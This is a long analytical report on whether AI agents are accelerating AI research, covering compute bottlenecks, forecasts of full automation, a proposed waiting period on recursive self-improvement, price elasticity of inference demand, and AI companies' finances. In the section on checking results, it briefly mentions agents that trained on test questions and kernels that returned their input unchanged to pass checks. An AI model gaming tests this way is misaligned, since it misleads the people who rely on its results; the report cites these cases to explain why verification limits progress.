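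OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's Epoch AI analysis, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Among the heaviest-using tenth of researchers, use rose from around $1,000 a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the highest figure was $23,000 a day by November. A researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day, so at list prices, some researchers' agents now cost several times as much as the researchers do.

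A 20% saving on serving lets the same chips support 25% more use, which covers only about ten days' growth in research use at that rate. Most of the extra computing must therefore come from new chips or from a larger share of the existing ones, so OpenAI's research agents would have multiplied in 2026 even without Sol's new kernels.

### Chips for experiments

An agent can think of a new training method in minutes, but it needs chips to find out whether the method works. If chips are scarce, adding more agents may just lengthen the queue. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, described by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, labour and experiments share the credit:

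- pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same research compute, progress is then only three and a half times as fast. The company with 100 chips speeds up its research by 13% if it keeps the old division of chips, and doubles the pace if it moves all the spare chips to agents.

Whether a loop can run on fixed hardware depends on whether better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for agents. If it only reduces the compute needed for agents, labour grows with A while research compute stays the same, and progress accelerates only if β is below 0.55. If it also reduces the compute needed for experiments by the same factor, labour and effective research compute both grow with A, and progress accelerates for any β below 1. A wide range of plausible β values lies between 0.55 and 1.

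Eth and Davidson argue for the second case, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. They use the same point to answer the objection that training a new model from scratch takes months, since runs can get shorter as training gets more efficient. But the argument is stronger for training methods than for serving software. A faster inference kernel helps experiments in which a model writes many answers, as in reinforcement learning, but does much less for pre-training. And a company that always tests its ideas on larger models will use up the compute it saves.

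METR's finding gives some idea of how much labour Anthropic must have gained. Cotra (2026) worked this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress in capability comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If only the software part speeds up, it has to more than double for the total to double. For example, if software used to provide half of the growth, it must now run three times as fast, and if it provided two-thirds, 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
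2. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. This is encouragingly close to the tenfold figure, but Cotra calls that figure very uncertain, and people are not reliable judges of how much faster they work.

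Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers suddenly get much more done has a strong reason to give them more chips, because otherwise their new ideas would go untested. Accounting for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Greenblatt's exponents lead to a similar figure, since labour's share is 55%, and 55% of 80% is 44%.

If Tadepalli is right, the loop still exists, but each turn needs more hardware. That hardware costs money, takes time to build, and takes up data centre space that could serve paying customers. Tadepalli points out that the same finding makes limits on research computing more attractive to regulators, because they would restrict the input that AI agents cannot supply for themselves.

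### How hard the next idea is to find

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how thorough it was. Cotra notes that the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because human research teams are growing at about the same rate as before.

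Some history suggests that researchers have yet to try many good ideas. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did. Many researchers already knew about its central component, attention. If people can miss a discovery that important for two years, a large number of tireless AI agents might find others quickly.

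Patel also helped fund a comparison of public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, described in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. Agents can already do this work to some extent, as in the Ramp experiment with mislabelled data. But public datasets may not be representative of the ones frontier companies keep secret.

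The outlook is different for serving software, because hardware sets a limit that engineers can calculate. Real systems run at 20–50% of their theoretical peak, according to the explainer discussed in the first section, so perfect software could make them two to five times as fast. If each round of improvements yielded 25% more tokens, engineers would reach that limit in about three rounds starting from 50% of peak, or seven starting from 20%. The last rounds would probably bring the smallest gains, as in the column of shrinking savings.

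Speculative decoding, shorter answers, and smaller models that are just as good all get around this limit by changing how much work a task requires. Such smaller models come mainly from better training methods, and nobody knows how much better those methods can get. Davidson and Houlden use human learning as one guide to how far software could still improve. People learn to talk and reason from far less text than a language model is trained on, which suggests a lot of room for improvement, though it doesn't show how to achieve it.

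Almost all of Sol's reported savings are in the area closer to its limit. A third or fourth round of kernel work could therefore save much less, even if AI agents were improving quickly, and that drop would be little evidence of whether progress in training methods was speeding up.

### Whether checking can keep up

More ideas and more experiments are useful only if someone can tell which ones worked. Part of that job is still human, and it limits the overall speed-up much as a kernel's share of the running time limits what a faster kernel can save:

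- overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work that stays at human speed + remaining share ÷ AI's speed-up)

If half of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the speed. Thomas Kwa of METR applies this reasoning to code, arguing that faster coding can at most double the output if everything else is a strict bottleneck and used to take half the time. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, because people can work on different projects when coding becomes faster, and AI also speeds up some of the other tasks.

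The formula is a useful test of Cotra's estimate. Labour can become ten times as productive only if less than a tenth of the work still takes as long as it did before. Reading the agents' code, looking for cheating and deciding what to run next could easily take a research team more than a tenth of its former working time.

Results from OpenAI suggest that the speed-up is uneven. Udinmwen reports that by November, OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. The 20% saving that Sol found was also in inference. An agent can fail most inference tasks and still save money, provided automatic tests catch the failures.

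Patel thinks AI research has plenty of automatic tests. A model's error in predicting text it has never seen directly measures progress in pre-training. Developers could also test how fast a model learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements in learning methods tend to be general, so they should show up in many such tests. The transformer, for example, was designed for translation but turned out to be good at writing and generating images.

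Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, thinks this skips the hard part, which is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't exploit. Wu considers that most of the work of building advanced AI. The agents that trained on test questions and the kernels that returned their input unchanged support this view. Prediction error is harder to fake than most scores, but a company selling a legal assistant or a coding tool needs more than good text prediction.

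### How fast people expect it to go

In July, OpenAI predicted that it would improve efficiency faster as its models became better at working by themselves. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. But it was more careful than the July statement, warning that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the figures for code and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

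Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months, and would match the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

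Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI has gone from failing school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord observed that AI systems show little sign of asking deep new questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company will accept a training method that works even if nobody knows why.

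The analogy is good on this point but weaker on cost. Checking a proof by computer costs very little, whereas the final test of a new training method may be a full frontier run. AI could therefore become excellent at proposing methods without a matching increase in how many anyone can afford to test at full scale.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, expects a slower process. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he describes the fast scenario as a loop that runs on a fixed pool of chips and data, continues through many tenfold gains, and delivers perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too thin to put the chance of this above 10–20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

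Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the same chance at over 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. The two disagree less than those dates suggest, because both think rapid acceleration is likely enough to plan for. They differ mainly in how far they expect the loop to run before it reaches a limit, and METR's year of data from a single company is too short to show who is right.

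Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes the speed-up keeps growing at its recent rate, which requires a ratio well above 1 and enough chips for the experiments. A company that had doubled its pace once and then lacked either the ratio or the chips to keep accelerating would have produced the same data up to October 2026.

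### The proposed waiting period

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that work on safety could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his second essay, proposes legislation that includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

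During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model. How much this holds them back depends on how fast models are improving. With a 75-day wait, research agents would always be about two and a half months behind. If each year's models are twice as useful as the previous year's, the lag makes the agents 13% less useful. If usefulness doubles every month, it makes them 82% less useful. The rule would therefore strongly restrain a fast loop while hardly affecting a slow one.

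In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The figures are medians from wide ranges and assume the wait applies to every improvement, however small.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
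| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait and limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Those limits would matter more if Tadepalli is right about the role of chips. If the loop is slower than the AI Futures Project expects, the wait would delay these milestones by less.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment for each model that advances the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,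 because research on new methods continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The rule would be hard to apply to work that lowers serving costs. Amodei counts making the chips' mathematical operations more efficient among the "mundane and unremarkable" uses of AI, and a faster inference kernel does not make a model more capable. Under the rule as Amodei describes it, a developer could probably let its newest model rewrite the serving software on the first day and use the freed chips to run more copies of the old model for research. In the 100-chip example, that would give the company up to three and a half times as much research labour.

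## What cheaper inference does to demand for computing power

A company that frees some of its chips with better software can give them to researchers or cut its prices. If it cuts prices, customers may use so much more AI that the company ends up needing more chips than before.

The British economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that using coal more efficiently would increase the amount burned. Steam engines had become far more efficient, yet Britain was burning more coal than ever, because cheap steam power had spread to work where it had once been too expensive. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. A rebound of 40% means extra use cancels 40% of the expected saving. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total consumption rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

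### When a saving raises total computing

The price elasticity of demand, written ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. For larger price changes, a common formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same throughout:

- new use = old use × (new price ÷ old price)^(−ε)

Suppose better software cuts the computing needed per token to a fraction x of its old level, and the seller cuts the price to the same fraction. Use is then multiplied by x^(−ε), while each token needs only x times as much computing:

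- change in total computing = x × x^(−ε) = x^(1−ε)

Because x is less than 1, the result exceeds 1 only if the exponent is negative, so total computing rises only if ε is greater than 1. If price and computing per token both halve, x is 0.5:

| Elasticity | Use | Total computing | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | Unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 183% |

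Customers' total spending changes by the same factor as total computing here, because the price and the computing per token fell together. The two separate when the seller also accepts a smaller margin. If the price falls to x but computing per token falls only to y, a larger fraction, then:

- change in total computing = y × x^(−ε)
- change in total spending = x^(1−ε)

OpenAI cut Luna's price to 20% of its old level, while Sol's reported savings lowered serving cost to about 70%. With x = 0.2 and y = 0.7, the results are:

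| Elasticity | Use | Total computing | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 1.6 times | 0.45 times |
| 1 | 5 times | 3.5 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 7.8 times | 2.2 times |

If prices fall by a factor of x = 5 and the computing needed per unit of use falls by 30% (a factor of y ≈ 1.43), total computing rises when the elasticity of demand is above log y ÷ log x, or about 0.22. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 55% less, but serving them takes 57% more computing. A price war can therefore leave AI companies short of both chips and the revenue to pay for them. If a company instead keeps its price the same and takes the whole saving as profit, use doesn't change and the company needs 30% less computing.

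### What happened to use in 2026

The average cost of a token on Vercel's gateway fell to 43.3% of its April level by October, and Woolf notes that total spending rose over the same period. Level spending would have bought about 2.3 times as many tokens (1 ÷ 0.433), so customers must have bought more than that. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity above 1.

The monthly figures make that reading doubtful. The figures below for May come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and those for June come from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). For July, Vercel gives the changes in price and spending, which together imply the growth in tokens.

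| Month | Average price per token | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Up almost 20% | +20% | +43% |
| June | Flat | +29% | +27% |
| July | −13.6% | +59% | +37% |

Over the three months, token use grew about 2.5-fold, while the average price ended roughly where it had been in April. Customers bought more tokens in May even though the price was rising, and by the end of June, before the price had fallen at all, they were using about 55% more than in April. Much of the growth must have had causes other than falling prices, such as new customers, better models and more work for agents. Woolf attributes the rise in spending to models getting better faster than they got cheaper.

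Part of the later fall in price came from customers switching to cheaper models. Open-weight models supplied 11% of the gateway's tokens in April and 29% in June. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) puts their share at 56% by August. In July, Anthropic's models supplied 30% of the tokens, at an average price 4.4 times that of other companies' models. If customers had moved half of those tokens to other companies' models at their average price, the overall average would have fallen by 25% without any seller changing a price.

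Switching to smaller models reduces computing as well as bills, since a small model uses less computing per token than a flagship. Cached tokens take hardly any. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Chris Clark, a co-founder of the model marketplace OpenRouter, who says average prices are falling partly because cached text makes up a growing share of agents' work. Token use can therefore double while demand for computing power rises much less.

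### Spending by American companies

Data from Ramp, a financial software company that tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses, show a weaker response to falling prices. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the average price these businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Token use kept rising, but spending on tokens was flat in August and September. In October, spending rose 1.65% while the price fell 21%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). If both figures cover the same purchases, token use grew by about 29%.

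Nearly flat spending during a price fall implies an elasticity of about 1 only if nothing else was raising use. If companies would have used 10% more tokens in October even at the old price, the price cut raised use by only 17%, and the elasticity is about 0.7.

Demand also depends on a few customers. The top 1% of businesses bring in about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies. These businesses cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, but in October the median firm in this group spent 9% more than in September. It spent $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median business.

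Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg in September that companies were steering employees towards cheaper models, but he later gave more weight to price cuts. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) shows that expensive frontier models take up 25% of a company's AI spending soon after it starts buying AI, and 64% by its 21st month. Whether companies pay less for the same model or move to a smaller one matters to chipmakers, because only the move to a smaller model reduces the computing needed for each token.

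Kharazian also disputes that demand is limitless. A typical company's AI spending grows by 23.6% a month in the first year, but by month 18 the rate has fallen to 6.8%, which is still enough to double spending in a year. The slowdown seems to come partly from companies' experience with AI, so lower prices alone may not reverse it.

Earlier news was more favourable to the Jevons argument. In September, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported that Citadel Securities had found that cheaper tokens raised both use and total spending. Morgan Stanley expected competition from Chinese companies to increase overall demand for computing by bringing in customers who could not previously afford AI. Mills also noted that OpenRouter traffic to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose 172% in one week, but a rise like that after a release can come largely from people switching from other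 models.

By 30 November, Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that use had surged while spending growth had slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives the most extreme monthly figures. Token use rose 79%, the average price fell 39%, and spending rose 8%, after growing 40% in October. EconoTimes doesn't name the source of its data, and Ramp's data show total spending up only 0.6% in November, but both sets of figures show use growing much faster than spending.

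### Estimating the elasticity

To separate the effect of price from everything else that changes demand, researchers need prices that vary while the product stays the same. OpenRouter supplies some, because several companies host the same open-weight model there at different prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared each host's daily tokens with its price, adjusting for differences in speed, delay and the length of text it accepts. They estimated the elasticity in three ways:

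| What the estimate adjusts for | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Differences between days | 0.55 |
| Differences between days and between models | 1.08 |
| Each model's popularity on each day, and each host's usual popularity for that model | 1.11 |

The lowest estimate understates the effect of price because better models both cost more and attract more use. Demirer and colleagues prefer the third estimate, which compares hosts of the same model on the same day. Its standard error is 0.22, so the plausible range is about 0.7 to 1.5, which includes values above and below the threshold.

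The elasticity measures demand for one host, so even a value of 1.11 would not mean that cheaper AI raises total computing. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens, and one cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more. If eight of those came from its rival, the market grew by only three tokens, or 1.5%, while the average price fell by about 5%. The elasticity for the whole market would be about 0.3. Some of the response to price may also come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, since the software often chooses the host and takes price into account.

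For these reasons, Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They leave the long run open, because companies need time to find uses for cheaper AI and to build software around it. Total use on OpenRouter also rarely jumped above its trend when a major model came out, with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 as the main exception.

Two other analyses of OpenRouter data reach similar conclusions. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi estimates the elasticity at almost exactly 1 and finds that price explains only 18% of the variation in a given model's use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, calls demand inelastic overall but reports that some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose. All three analyses rely on the same marketplace, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenRouter's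 customers can switch models very easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most.

Growth over several years is consistent with a higher elasticity. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, a nearly 14,000-fold increase in 32 months. If the cost of a given capability fell tenfold a year, the fast end of Epoch AI's range, it fell about 460-fold over those 32 months. With an elasticity of 1.11, that would increase use 900-fold, and other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of 15. Price could explain all of the growth only if the elasticity were about 1.55. But OpenRouter was a small company in early 2024 and has since won many new customers, so other causes must have contributed a good deal.

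Demand is also growing faster for cheap models. *AI交易裂缝扩大* (许) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that total token demand had risen about 18-fold since December 2025, while demand for the most profitable frontier models had grown only half as fast. It also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who describes demand for computing as highly sensitive to price and suspects that much of it exists only when computing is almost free. But if total demand were that sensitive, price cuts should have raised spending sharply. Slok's description fits how customers choose between sellers better than how much they use in total.

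### Why agents can raise the bill

A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens each job takes. At GPT-6 Sol's September prices, a question with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 0.7 cents. The 50-call agent session in the first section costs $1.11, about 160 times as much. It uses about 2,300 times as many tokens, but the bill grows much less because most of them are cached.

If a company replaces chat questions with agent sessions, its bill can rise even after a large price cut. The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that the inference cost of an agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028. If the price per token fell by 90% by then, each workflow would have to use more than 50 times as many tokens for its cost to rise that much. This is possible if agents take on much longer jobs, but a single forecast is weak evidence that they will.

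Agents already make up much of the use of AI models. Vercel found that they accounted for 59% of its token volume, double their share six months earlier. But few agents seem to run unattended. Ramp found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday's share would be closer to one-seventh, or 14%. As long as employees have to start and supervise agents, working hours will limit how much extra use a price cut can bring.

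Companies also differ in what they do with the savings. The investor Tunguz quotes the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which sends suitable requests to cheaper models and has in some cases kept costs roughly flat while its token use grew exponentially. Tunguz concludes that buyers spend their savings on more intelligence. But Lindy, which he also quotes, seems to have kept at least part of its savings. It moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's and says this saves it millions of dollars.

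### Ord and Epoch AI on lasting costs

Toby Ord argues that inference costs will last, partly because reinforcement learning encourages longer outputs and partly because it brings poor returns. He bases the second point on a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Using 100 times as much computing for inference raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. If each hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning brings roughly half the gain, matching the improvement from inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training.

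Epoch AI illustrated its reply with a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it. If costs fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord had examined the cost of models that were the best available at release, so his figures can't show how cheap the same ability became later.

Epoch AI was also sceptical of the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axis, and the chart had few data points. Results also depend on the training method. In one later comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1's, a newer method improved results more than twice as fast as a common older one for the same increase in computing power.

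Epoch AI's argument is more convincing for jobs that stay the same, such as sorting customers' emails. At its estimated rate of price decline, the agent session would cost no more than today's chat question within two to three years. Ord's argument still matters for total spending, because many customers use the savings to try harder jobs. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token was fairly stable in 2025, even though the price of GPT-4's level of ability had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Customers had moved to better models as the old ones got cheaper.

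Not all customers moved to the best models. In December 2025, nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an intelligence index where the top model scored above 0.7. Work that a mid-range model can do well becomes cheaper every year, and the lasting cost Ord describes falls mainly on customers who need frontier models.

### Demand from AI research

AI companies use their own models heavily, and the price customers pay hardly affects that use. Their research teams care about how useful an agent is and how many chips it needs. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 announcement, the share of the company's research computing that went to running coding models grew 100-fold over six months, while its internal agents' token use grew about 22-fold.

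The difference between the two figures is another reason not to treat tokens as a measure of computing. If OpenAI's total research computing had stayed the same and both figures covered the same work, computing per token would have risen about 4.5-fold. Researchers may have moved to larger models or longer sessions, or the figures may cover different activities. The share must have started at 1% or less to grow 100-fold, and it can't do so again because it can't exceed 100%. Another 100-fold increase in computing would need a much larger supply of chips.

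Research use could keep demand for chips high even if customers respond weakly to price cuts. Suppose the company in the earlier example, with 90 chips for customers and 10 for research agents, halves both its price and its computing per token. At an elasticity of 0.5, serving customers would then take 64 chips, so the research agents would have to use 36 to keep the total at 100. Because each token needs half as much computing, the agents' token use would have to grow about sevenfold. The token use of OpenAI's research agents grew three times as much in half a year.

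Research teams' demand for chips depends partly on payments from customers and otherwise on money from investors, so a long fall in revenue would eventually limit how many chips those teams can have.

### Chips, rents and data centres

Chip rents are better evidence of demand for computing than token counts are, because they reflect research and training as well as paid use. Rents have risen while token prices have fallen. In November the monthly rental price of Nvidia's A100 rose 4.4%, the H100's 6.7% and the newer B200's 10.9%, according to EconoTimes. Rising rents and nearly flat spending on tokens fit the Luna calculation, in which lower margins raise demand for chips without raising revenue. But a shortage of new chips would also push rents up.

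Phillips argues that the widening gap between chip rents and token prices makes lasting profits unlikely any time soon. Rents and token prices can't be compared directly, because better software and smaller models let a chip produce more tokens per hour. The H100's rent rose by about 17% between the first quarter and early September, and the token price indexes of Ramp and the research firm Silicon Data had roughly halved by late October. To keep the same percentage margin, a provider would have needed about 2.3 times as many tokens per chip-hour. Sol's reported savings are equivalent to about 1.4 times as many. Newer chips, smaller models and more caching could have made up the difference, but without them a provider's margin would have shrunk.

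Companies are building as if demand will keep growing quickly. Goldman Sachs expects capital spending by the largest American cloud companies to rise 38%, from $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027. New chips will also do more work per dollar than old ones, so capacity should grow faster than spending. Phillips expects higher borrowing costs and local opposition to construction to make AI more expensive to provide. Both could also delay some of the new capacity.

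The table compares three simplified outcomes of further price cuts with what happened in November, assuming that the supply of chips grows steadily.

| Situation | Token use | Spending on tokens | Chip rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers respond strongly | Up sharply | Up | Up |
| Customers respond weakly, and margins shrink | Up | Flat or down | Up |
| Efficiency grows faster than use | Up slowly | Down | Down |
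| November 2026 | Up | Up 0.6–8% | Up 4–11% |

Falling demand for computing would probably show first in the price of renting chips, since spot prices can change within days, while data centres take years to build. Cloud companies would have idle chips even during working hours, and customers would let contracts lapse or renew them at lower rates. Token use could still be rising while this happened. If it grew by 20% while the computing per token fell by 30%, total computing would fall by 16%.

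The companies most at risk are those that borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of their bonds vulnerable if token prices fall. Larger companies are less exposed, but their returns are already falling. Goldman Sachs estimates that the return on invested capital at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has dropped from 40% to 25%, the lowest since its data began in 2016. Some of that drop would occur even in a healthy boom, because companies pay for data centres before they earn anything from them.

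## How cheaper models change competition among AI companies

A company that makes its AI cheaper to run may keep the savings or pass them on to customers. Some of the savings may also go to chip owners, who charged higher rents in 2026 while token prices fell. Rivals also gain if they learn the cost-cutting method.

Suppose every seller of a certain kind of model spends $1.00 per million tokens on serving and charges $1.20. If one of them finds a way to cut that cost by 20%, it can keep charging $1.20 and double its profit from 20 to 40 cents per million tokens. Once the others find the same saving, they can charge $1.00 and still earn 20 cents, and the first company has to match them. Customers then get the whole saving. The first company's extra profit therefore depends on how long the others take to find the saving.

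### Paying back fixed costs

Gross profit is what remains of revenue after serving costs. A company has to pay for training, research and most of its staff out of it, and those costs don't shrink when tokens get cheaper to produce:

- volume needed = fixed costs ÷ (price − serving cost per token)

If a company's serving cost falls from $1.00 to $0.50 per million tokens and it cuts its price from $3.00 to $1.50, its gross margin stays at two-thirds of the price, but its gross profit per million tokens falls from $2.00 to $1.00. It must then sell twice as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. To recover $3 billion of fixed costs, it would have to sell 3,000 trillion tokens rather than 1,500 trillion.

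| New price | Gross profit per million tokens | Volume needed for the old gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $2.50 | 0.8 times |
| $2.50 | $2.00 | Unchanged |
| $1.50 | $1.00 | 2 times |
| $1.00 | $0.50 | 4 times |

At a price of $2.50, the company passes its 50 cents of savings on to customers. At $1.50, customers save $1.50, and the extra dollar comes out of the company's profit. Usage doubles when the price halves only if the elasticity of demand is at least 1, and the estimates in the previous section make it doubtful that the whole market responds that strongly.

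A company can gain by cutting its price if it takes enough customers from a competitor. Suppose two companies sell equal amounts at $3.00 per unit, and each unit costs $0.50 to serve. If one cuts its price to $2.50 and sells 60% more, mostly to the other's customers, its gross profit rises by 28%. If the other matches the cut and the market's price elasticity of demand is 0.5, each sells about 10% more but earns 12% less gross profit than before. Both would have earned more by staying at $3.00, but neither can rely on the other to do so.

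### What the accounts show

The press reported OpenAI's audited results for 2025. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions diverged in 2026. The quarterly figures below come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An S-1 is the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public.

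| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | −150% | 19% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding certain expenses, such as the shares Anthropic gives to staff. With all expenses included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

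OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.51 in the second. Its adjusted loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, because costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

According to Dina, Bloomberg credited OpenAI's growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into agents. Revenue rose by almost half in a quarter when prices fell, so the cuts can't have done much immediate harm, but the new models make it impossible to tell how much the cuts helped. The September cuts came eight days before the quarter ended, so both companies' results for the last three months of 2026 will be the first to reflect them fully.

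Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from about 70 cents at the end of 2025. Cutting the entire computing bill by 20% would have raised revenue per dollar only from 70 cents to 88 cents. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other causes, such as higher sales from capacity the company was already paying for.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those partners kept 20% of those sales, an assumed figure, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue without their share would be about $15.3 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

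### Chips that a company has to pay for anyway

Tully reports that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, of which it cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70%. At the third quarter's pace, the company's revenue would take six and a half years to add up to that much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

A company that rents chips by the month can respond to more efficient software by renting fewer, but one that has to pay for its chips regardless saves nothing until it finds a use for the spare capacity, such as giving the chips to its researchers or selling more tokens. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, it is worth selling those tokens at almost any price above the cost of electricity. Efficient software can therefore make a price war worse when companies have more capacity than customers want.

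Anthropic sold shares partly to pay for this growth. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026) and announced two days later that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026). The company received about $91.6 billion before fees, and existing shareholders received the rest. That $91.6 billion would cover OpenAI's losses for about two years at their third-quarter rate. Together with the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments that Tully reports, it equals a little under half the value of the contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel.

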